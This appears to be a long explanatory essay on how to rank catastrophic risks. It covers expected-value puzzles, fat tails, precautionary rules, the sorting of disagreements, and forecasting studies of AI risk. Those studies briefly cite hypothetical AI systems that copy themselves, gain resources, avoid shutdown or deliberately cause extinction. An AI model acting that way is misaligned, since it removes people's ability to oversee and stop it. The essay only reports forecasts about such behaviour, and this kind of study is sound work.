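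Many people want existing people to live well but don't think the world gets better just because it contains more people. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He observes that anyone who holds it, but also thinks extinction would be terrible for reasons beyond the deaths it causes, needs to explain how the two views fit together.

Neutrality is hard to state consistently, though. If creating a child with a good life is exactly as good as creating nobody, and so is creating the same child with an even better life, then the two lives are equally good to create. Yet most people would say that a couple who could give the child either life should choose the better one. Defenders of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by saying that creating someone is neither better nor worse than creating nobody, without being exactly as good, but that answer makes some comparisons between populations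 impossible.

Rejecting the value of extra lives doesn't fully answer Parfit either. He expected support from two groups who disagree about nearly everything else. Utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness, while the other group, which cares little about the sum of happiness, would mourn the lost achievements in science, art and justice, most of which may be centuries away. Someone in the second group can believe that merely possible people have no claim on anyone and still think extinction far worse than a war that kills 99% of people. This view is difficult to use in a calculation because nobody has a convincing way to convert lost science and art into a number of deaths.

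Governments may not need to settle the question. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They consider arguments from the far future unsuitable for a democracy because such arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. In a cost-benefit analysis using the US Department of Transportation's figure of roughly $13 million per death prevented, for example, Hazard C's 8,000 expected deaths would justify spending about $100 billion a year worldwide to eliminate it. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so protecting its own residents would justify more than $4 billion of that.

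### How continuing risk shrinks the future

Bostrom's figure depends on the assumption that if humanity avoids one catastrophe, it will survive for the rest of its billion years. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that people who believe extinction is likely can't easily assume this. Surviving one danger is worth less if many others remain.

In a simple version of the argument, each century has the same risk of extinction, r, and the same value, v, if humanity survives it. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. A programme that removes a fraction f of this century's risk lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, so its value is f × r × v/r = f × v, which does not depend on r. Eliminating all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, whether that risk was 1% or 20%. A century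 of life for billions of people is worth a great deal, but much less than a billion years of it.

Applying this to hazard C greatly changes its expected harm. The table assumes 100 million births a year, about the number needed to maintain a population of 8 billion if people live for 80 years. C's total includes the 8 billion people alive now.

| Future people who count | Number lost if C strikes | C's expected loss per year |
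|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8,000 |
| Those expected if other causes pose a 1 in 500 yearly risk of extinction | 50 billion | 58,000 |
| Those expected if other causes pose a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk | 10 trillion | 10 million |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ | 10,000 trillion | 10 billion |

A yearly risk of 1 in 500 is about 18% per century, within the 10–20% range that Bostrom called typical of estimates for this century. On that assumption, C is about six times as bad as B, rather than a million times. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that such calculations often neglect how populations change. If the world's population eventually settled at one billion, every figure for future people in the middle two rows would be roughly an eighth as large.

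Supporters of the larger numbers can reply that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, perhaps because people learn to control dangerous technologies. If the 1 in 500 risk lasted for a century and then fell permanently to 1 in a million a year, the expected number of future people would be about 82 trillion. Thorstad thinks this is their best reply, but doubts that the risk will fall like this.

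However, doubt may not be enough to defeat it. Someone who gives this optimistic scenario only a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the 1 in 500 risk to continue forever, should put C's expected loss at about 880,000 lives a year, 15 times the figure without the optimistic scenario. Nearly all of that loss comes from a possibility the person considers very unlikely. A sceptic therefore has to argue either that the chance of lasting safety is far below 1%, or that such a small chance shouldn't control the decision.

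### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The worst possible death toll is known for hazards A, B and C, but not for many real hazards, and the average toll may depend on it. The average toll of pandemic influenza, for example, depended almost entirely on the 1918 outbreak. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are likely enough to have this much effect on the average.

The economist Martin Weitzman took this to its limit in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption (goods and services) in the future. Under certain assumptions, the answer has no upper limit:

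1. An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as people get poorer, without limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. People don't know how widely future outcomes could vary, and have too little evidence to find out, which gives the distribution a fat tail.
3. There is no floor below which consumption can't fall.

As a simplified example, suppose that a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit of consumption 100 times as valuable. The table shows that value multiplied by the probability of each fall, for a fat-tailed distribution and a thin-tailed one.

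| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: product | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

In the thin-tailed case, the products shrink and their sum never exceeds 1.12. Worse outcomes add more to the total in the fat-tailed case, even though they are less likely. Each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit.

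William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that this result requires both a fat tail and the assumption that a total loss of consumption would be infinitely bad. Anyone who accepts that assumption should accept almost any sacrifice to avoid the slightest chance of such a loss from any source, and people don't behave that way. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to cut emissions after evidence of severe warming appeared. Broome objects to the lack of a limit on the simpler ground that humans are a finite species on a finite planet.

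A floor on consumption does remove the infinity. In the example, the fat-tailed total is 11 if consumption can't fall below a hundredth of its present level, and 111 if the floor is a thousandth. But nobody can work out the right floor from past data. Weitzman accepted that the infinity wasn't to be taken literally, and concluded that cost-benefit results for such risks depend heavily on assumptions about extremes, a point that Nordhaus's reply doesn't refute.

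The probability of an extreme outcome is a factual matter, and estimates of it can change with new evidence. Broome reported that more than half of the available estimates gave at least a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by over 6.7°C. By 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered a range of 2–5°C very likely for the same doubling. Very high warming now looks less probable than it did when Weitzman and Broome wrote, so anyone who relies on their argument has to use the newer figures.

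### Very small probabilities

Expected values cause problems when the stakes can grow without limit. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to use magic powers to help an enormous number of people in return. Suppose the victim thinks the chance that this is true is one in a quintillion (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). If the stranger promises to save ten quintillion lives, handing over the wallet saves ten lives in expectation. If the victim becomes more doubtful, the stranger can offset the doubt by promising to save more lives.

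Some arguments about the far future have a similar structure. Bostrom calculates that the future could hold at least 10⁵² lives if minds could run on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion people. Unlike the mugger, Bostrom doesn't invent his numbers, but in both cases the possible benefit is so large that it outweighs almost any doubt.

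One response is to ignore probabilities below a cut-off. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who always maximise expected value can end up poor or dead chasing prizes they will almost certainly never get. He suggests a cut-off of about one in two quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignored. Hazard C, at 1 in a million a year, is below Buffon's cut-off and far above Monton's.

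Whether a risk falls below a cut-off can depend on how people describe it. Suppose hazard B is a pandemic that any of 20 viruses could start, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance per year. Together they have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 10 million people. An analyst who lists the viruses separately and applies Buffon's cut-off to each would ignore all of them, and therefore all of B, even though listing them separately doesn't reduce the danger.

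The analyst can avoid this by applying the cut-off to the risk curve, which gives the total chance of at least 10 million deaths. The analyst still has to choose a time horizon. B's chance of striking on any one day is about 1 in 365,000, so someone who applied Buffon's cut-off a day at a time would never prepare for it. Applying a cut-off to each person's own risk is also unsafe. Hazard A is certain to kill 1,000 people a year, but if everyone is equally exposed, each of the world's 8 billion people has only a 1 in 8 million chance of being killed by it that year.

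Even a carefully chosen cut-off has drawbacks. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The person can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of providing ten years, then swap that for one offering 100 years at 99.9% of the previous chance, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them, the ticket offers an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

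Someone who accepts every swap gives up a guaranteed year for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Anyone who stops along the way refuses a vastly larger reward to avoid a slightly lower chance of winning. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last isn't better than the first, which would make it hard to rank options at all. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has at least one of these unattractive features.

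Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that never acting on tiny chances has even stranger consequences. A person who refuses to do so may have to rank two present-day policies differently depending on how many people suffered in ancient Egypt, although neither policy can affect them. Parfit had raised a similar objection to the view that the average quality of life is what matters, since that view would make research in Egyptology relevant to whether a couple should have children. Wilkinson's argument makes a cut-off look less like common sense, but few people would want to pay the mugger because of it. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to resolve the problem.

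This puzzle doesn't affect risks of several per cent, and most published estimates of existential risk are at least that high. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) cites estimates of 1 in 6 and nearly 1 in 5 for this century. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is nearly 40 times Buffon's cut-off. These estimates may be wrong, but that is a dispute about evidence. A person who accepts a 5% chance of disaster can't dismiss it as a Pascal's mugging, just as a person with a 5% chance of a house fire can't dismiss the need for insurance.

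The puzzle can return when one person is deciding what to do. A researcher whose career cuts a 5% risk to 4.9999% lowers it by one in a million, far too little for anyone to detect. With 8 billion lives at stake, the expected benefit is still 8,000 lives. Voting and road safety are similar because the benefit of one act is uncertain but the combined effect of many can be large. The comparison fails if the chance of making any difference is closer to one in a quintillion, or if the expected benefit is large only because it assumes an enormous future.

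### Precautionary rules

Precautionary principles are meant for cases where analysts can't give a probability that anyone trusts. Under the weak version, as Buchak describes it, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions. The strong version requires serious precautions whenever nobody can rule out serious harm.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because precautions can be dangerous too. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he proposes a narrower rule that regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case even if they can't reliably estimate its likelihood. At a minimum, they should include the social and economic damage that follows a disaster when they calculate expected harm. They may also pay more than the expected harm to prevent it, as people do when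 they buy insurance. But regulators still have to consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

This differs from maximin, the rule of always choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Maximin would put hazard C ahead of A and B however unlikely C was. If C's chance were one in a trillion a year, its expected deaths would be 0.008 a year, yet a government with money to eliminate only one hazard would have to spend it on C and let A kill 1,000 people every year. The economist John Harsanyi likewise objected that maximin would require a New Yorker with a dull job to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the flight there might crash.

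Maximin also has odd implications when no option is completely safe. Bostrom points out that humanity can't eliminate every risk of extinction, so extinction is the worst case whatever anyone does. People following maximin would then choose whatever is best on the assumption that the world is about to end, which would mean giving up on prevention and enjoying the time left.

A defender of maximin can limit it to cases where probabilities are unavailable and one option avoids the catastrophe without giving up much. This makes the rule much more plausible, but minimizing expected harm would usually lead to the same choice. The decision is harder when the precaution could itself be disastrous. Closing nuclear power stations removes the chance of a reactor accident, but if coal replaces them, air pollution kills more people every year and the chance of extreme warming rises.

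## Finding out what people still disagree about

Two people can agree on the question, share their estimates and explain how much weight they give a small chance of disaster, and still put different hazards first. It helps to find out what kind of disagreement is left, because better data might settle a dispute about how often a hazard occurs but won't settle one about fairness.

### Sorting a dispute into four kinds

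A disagreement about the greatest risk can be about words, facts, values or action. One question helps to reveal each.

| Kind of dispute | Question that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Words | Do you still disagree if neither of you may say "greatest risk"? |
| Facts | What likelihood and severity do you each give each hazard, over the same period? |
| Values | If you both accepted the same figures, would you still rank the hazards differently? |
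| Action | If you agreed on the ranking, would you still want to do different things? |

The questions work best in this order because people can't usefully compare probabilities until they know they are describing the same scenario, and they can't tell whether their values differ until they have set aside any difference in their figures. Many disputes involve more than one kind of disagreement, so it is worth asking all four questions even if the first reveals one.

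Suppose two people agree that hazard B has a 1 in 15,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. Its expected toll is about 667 deaths a year, below hazard A's 1,000, so the person who minimises expected deaths puts A first. The other person is more cautious and squares the probability of the better outcome, as Buchak's theory allows. This person treats B as equal to about 1,333 certain deaths and puts it first. They disagree because their attitudes to risk differ, even though they accept the same facts. New evidence could still lead them to the same ranking, because both would put B first if its probability were above 1 in 10,000, and both would put A first if it were below about 1 in 20,000.

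Other differences in values need their own follow-up questions. Asking people "Would your ranking change if you counted only people alive today?" shows whether they disagree about how much future people count. Fairness can also affect rankings. For example, A might kill only people who live beside factories that make goods for richer countries, while B threatens everyone equally. Someone might then rank A first because it is unfair, even if B's expected toll is ten times as high. Asking whether they would still rank A first if its victims were a random sample of humanity tests whether fairness is the reason.

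People who agree on which risk is worse can still disagree about how to spend money on them. Two officials might accept the original figures, on which B is worse, and know of a programme that would save 500 lives a year by halving A's toll. One thinks spending the same money on B would cut its probability by 1%, saving an average of 100 lives a year. The other thinks it would cut it by 10%, saving 1,000. This disagreement is also factual, but it is about what the money can achieve, so further research on how dangerous B is might not resolve it.

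*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, uses a similar scheme. It sorts the differences between "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A causal premise, such as the claim that competition between companies makes accidents more likely, would count as a fact in the table above. The paper has no separate category for action. It is useful to ask about action separately, because people who disagree about the facts sometimes want the same policy. The case for leaving it out is that people who agreed on every fact and value would presumably agree on what to do.

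### Disputes about words

The committee that spent four years failing to define "risk" suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. Kaplan, who told this story to a meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, half-jokingly proposed that half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half from people using different words with the same meaning. He hung both statements on his office wall and pointed to the relevant one when an argument started, which he said calmed people down remarkably well.

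People in Kaplan's own field used different words for the same thing. Many members of the society used "risk" to mean a dose-response curve, which shows what fraction of laboratory animals fall ill at each dose of a substance. This seemed to conflict with Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios. Kaplan pointed out that an animal falling ill is a scenario and the fraction that fall ill is its likelihood, so the curve fits the table.

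He probably took the idea too far when he blamed miscommunication for two centuries of argument over whether probability means frequency or confidence. Even if the two sides used separate words for frequency and confidence, they could still disagree about whether anyone should put a number on an event that has never happened, a question that matters a great deal for catastrophes.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for such cases in a 2011 paper on verbal disputes. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a part of their original disagreement that they can still state without it. If there is none, the dispute was only about the word. Otherwise, they can argue about that part instead. A related method is to replace the word with two terms, such as "risk-1" for likelihood and "risk-2" for expected harm, and see whether anyone still disagrees.

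In an example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes around the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never passes from its front to its side and then to its back. Once people say which of these they mean by "around", they no longer disagree.

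Chalmers recognised that the test is limited because some words may be too basic to replace. Two people who disagree about which hazard a government *ought* to deal with first may find no simpler way to express the disagreement, and it would be a mistake to conclude that they don't really disagree.

### Two arguments about hazards A and B

Maya and Leo both know that A kills 1,000 people every year and that B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. Maya says A is the greatest risk, and Leo says B is. A colleague asks them to explain their answers without using the words "greatest" or "risk".

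Maya says that A will kill people this year and B almost certainly won't. Leo says that B kills ten times as many people on average. Maya says she never doubted that, and Leo agrees that A is more likely to kill someone this year. The colleague asks whether either of them disputes anything the other has said. Neither does, so the argument is over.

Suppose Maya and Leo start with the same two claims, but nobody has told them how likely B is. The colleague bars the same words. This time Maya says, "A will kill more people on average," and Leo says, "No, B will." They now disagree about a sentence that doesn't contain the word "risk".

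The colleague asks for their figures. Both agree that A causes 1,000 deaths a year and that B would cause 10 million if it happened, but Leo puts B's chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and Maya puts it at 1 in 50,000. That makes B's expected deaths 10,000 a year for Leo and 200 for Maya. "Would you change your mind if Leo's figure were right?" the colleague asks. Maya says she would, and Leo says the same about hers. They therefore disagree only about how likely B is, because each would adopt the other's ranking if they accepted the other's estimate.

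They can then look for evidence. Maya mentions that B hasn't struck in 300 years of records. The chance of 300 quiet years was 74% if Leo is right and 99% if Maya is right, so the record favours her only slightly. They still disagree, but they know that they need better evidence about B, which arguing over the meaning of "risk" won't provide.

### When the label is worth having

In a third version, Maya and Leo accept all the same figures and understand what each other means by "greatest risk", but neither will let the other use the phrase. They object because their ministry has a fund for "the country's greatest risk", and the money will go to whichever hazard is given that name.

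In a 2013 paper, the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell described disputes like this, in which people use a word in a particular way to argue for how everyone should use it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. One of their examples is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the twentieth century's greatest athletes. Both sides can know everything about the horse's races and still disagree about whether "athlete" should include horses. They care because the title is an honour.

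"Greatest risk" is a similar title, since it can bring public attention, research grants and a place on a minister's agenda. Maya and Leo are using the term to argue about priorities, which is a dispute about values and action. Telling them that they are only arguing about a word would be accurate in a sense but wouldn't help.

Chalmers's test can still uncover this disagreement if the person applying it asks the right question. With the phrase barred, people agree on the answer to "How many people will each hazard kill?" but disagree on "Which hazard should get the fund?" The ministry could help by dropping the title and publishing the criteria for awarding the money, so that nobody has to win an argument about wording to get it.

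### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts gave much higher chances of an AI catastrophe than superforecasters did, and months of discussion did little to change that. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a follow-up that the institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why.

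The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two groups debated online and in one-on-one video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

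The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which could also include a permanent worldwide dictatorship over billions of people.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
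|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

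Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case closely matched what the opponents wrote. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing every human as an argument for lower risk. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

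Such projects also fairly often end without either side persuading the other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

### Looking for evidence that would change minds

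The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most had to have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much its possible answers would change a person's forecast, weighting each answer by how likely the person thought it was. An event that would greatly alarm someone therefore gets a low score if that person thinks it is nearly impossible.

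The group came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. The table shows five of the 33, with the median answers. Before they considered any of these events, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens |
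|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |

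Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign of important new evidence than follow it out of simple loyalty. The two groups' other top questions had little in common. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technologies capable of killing everyone and whether AI systems would actually seek power. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment.

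The best question for reducing disagreement was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about one point. Most of that would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if evaluators found no such abilities by the end of 2030. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

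Participants also disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Some in the concerned group would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than expected, while others would worry less because someone had caught the problem in time. One said that the forecast depended heavily on what counted as resisting shutdown, which shows how easily a question meant to settle a disagreement about facts can lead to one about definitions.

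The same thing happened with economic growth. The concerned group's median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, against 2% for the sceptics, and every sceptic's figure was below the lowest in the concerned group. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Despite the wide gap in forecasts, settling the economic question would therefore do little to bring the two sides together, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that on average it would move them further apart.

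Two familiar questions made no difference to the median participant in either group: whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI before using it.

### More kinds of harm and more time

The two groups came much closer when the organisers asked about other harms and longer periods.

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
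|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of a wider set of severe harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 5 |
| Any of the same severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

The wider set includes extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and people's average rating of their own lives falling below 4 out of 10. Across the first three rows, only the outcomes counted change. The ratio between the forecasts falls from 167 to about 5, but the gap in percentage points grows, so whether the groups "got closer" depends on the measure. Extending the time horizon to 1,000 years reduces both the ratio and the gap.

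The horizon matters because the groups expect harm at different times. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of one of these harms before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. (These are medians, so they don't add up exactly to the totals.) The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

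The sceptics and the concerned group largely agree that capable AI is coming. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Sceptics expected more obstacles afterwards, such as slow progress in robotics and important tasks that still needed a person. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

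The totals of 30% and 40% are close, but they contain different disasters. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction this century, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group (4% against 2%) that people would misuse AI in a way that made human lives much worse. Also, no one can check a forecast for the year 3023, and many participants stressed that they had little confidence in predictions so far ahead. Still, the figures show that these sceptics don't think AI is harmless, which someone who saw only their 0.12% might assume.

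Some of them didn't want a weaker response, either. One wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both are much too high. Judged by expected deaths alone, a 25% chance justifies 25 times as much spending as a 1% chance. But if a 1% chance already justifies more than any government is considering, the two sides can support the same policy today. These individual comments don't show how many sceptics would agree, or which policies they had in mind.

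### Differences that outlast the discussion

Rosenberg and colleagues connect much of the remaining disagreement to broader views of how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. Sceptics also put less trust in long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI behaving dangerously in practice. This helps explain why a theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' unchanged.

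This is still a dispute about facts, because AI either will or won't cause a catastrophe by 2100. But the two groups disagree about what counts as good evidence, so they can study the same event and draw different conclusions. That makes the dispute harder to settle than Maya and Leo's disagreement over the likelihood of hazard B. The study had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how common this is among experts.

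A record of accurate predictions could give people a reason to trust one outlook over the other, but superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the tournament's short-term questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of experts and superforecasters, and the two groups' views of AI's importance have moved closer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how large they expect AI's effect on society to be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which roughly halved the gap. A high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster expects harm, because a technology can be important without being dangerous.

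Superforecasters are now more pessimistic than experts about smaller AI disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%.

The same survey also gave separate forecasts of catastrophe for slow and rapid AI progress. If progress was slow until 2030, experts gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. If progress was rapid, they gave a 10% chance. So an expert who says 2% and one who says 10% might agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and disagree only about which kind is coming. Even when forecasters assumed the same pace of progress, some expected smaller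 disasters to prompt protective measures before that many people died, while others did not assume this would happen.

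## The dispute over AI's present harms and possible catastrophes

In May 2023, more than 100 professors of AI, along with other scholars and company executives, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics soon replied that talk of extinction was a distraction. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The two sides start from different estimates and sometimes use different measures, so they are not always answering the same question, though they seem to be. Others deny that people have to choose between the two concerns.

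### Four positions

Some critics think present harms should come first because they are already happening. Bender and Hanna, in *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype* (2023), point to wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Their position had not softened by May 2026, when their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* criticised a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on AI as an existential threat. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is milder. The group works on current and near-term problems and says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects when superintelligence gets most of the attention while existing systems already need rules.

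Others put catastrophe first. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving AI was "gambling with our lives". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* also quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher who stayed at the company, who put the risk above 10% within the next decade. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people within ten years averages 80 million expected deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. Anyone who accepts that figure can put catastrophe first on expected deaths alone, without counting future generations.

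The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't use such figures at all.

A fourth position is that present harms could themselves lead to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that fraud, surveillance, job losses and similar harms could gradually weaken society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

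### Whether the estimates can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids should hit from data on thousands of small impacts and some physics. No comparable theory covers AI, because the main unknowns are how the technology will develop and how people will govern it. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guesswork.

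They argue that a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. With one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. The number is so high partly because the two forecast different events. Comparing them on the same questions would take far fewer forecasts, though probably still more than most forecasters ever make.

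This is a strong argument against relying on the difference between 1% and one in a million, but it doesn't show that the true risk is low. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, since that is also a judgement about the same unprecedented event. They also remark that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their limit for optimism near 0.015%. For 8 billion people, even that comes to 1.2 million expected deaths. They would presumably answer that this figure is no more reliable than the guessed probability behind it.

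Their practical advice is less sceptical than the title suggests. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also have to be good if the risk is high, a test that isn't in the essay.

### What each pair disagrees about

Sorting the positions by the kinds of disagreement between them gives six pairs.

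| Pair | They differ over | The point at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms first / catastrophe first | Likelihood, values | How capable AI will become, and whose harm comes first |
| Present harms first / unreliable estimates | Severity | How much damage AI could help attackers do |
| Present harms first / accumulation | Severity | Whether everyday harms could end in collapse |
| Catastrophe first / unreliable estimates | Likelihood, values, action | Whether the estimates have a basis, and who has to prove what |
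| Catastrophe first / accumulation | Words, likelihood, action | Whether a slow collapse counts, and how probable it is |
| Unreliable estimates / accumulation | Likelihood, action | What evidence a scenario needs, and whether nuclear-style controls suit AI |

The first pair disagree mostly about likelihood. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender thinks today's tools have little in common with the thinking machines of fiction. If that is true and remains true, there is no AI takeover to rank. Values matter too. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy people in richer countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might put present harms first even if they thought catastrophe fairly likely. But extinction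 would kill people in poorer countries as well, so fairness is a weaker reason for putting present harms first if the chance of extinction is 10% than if it is 0.01%.

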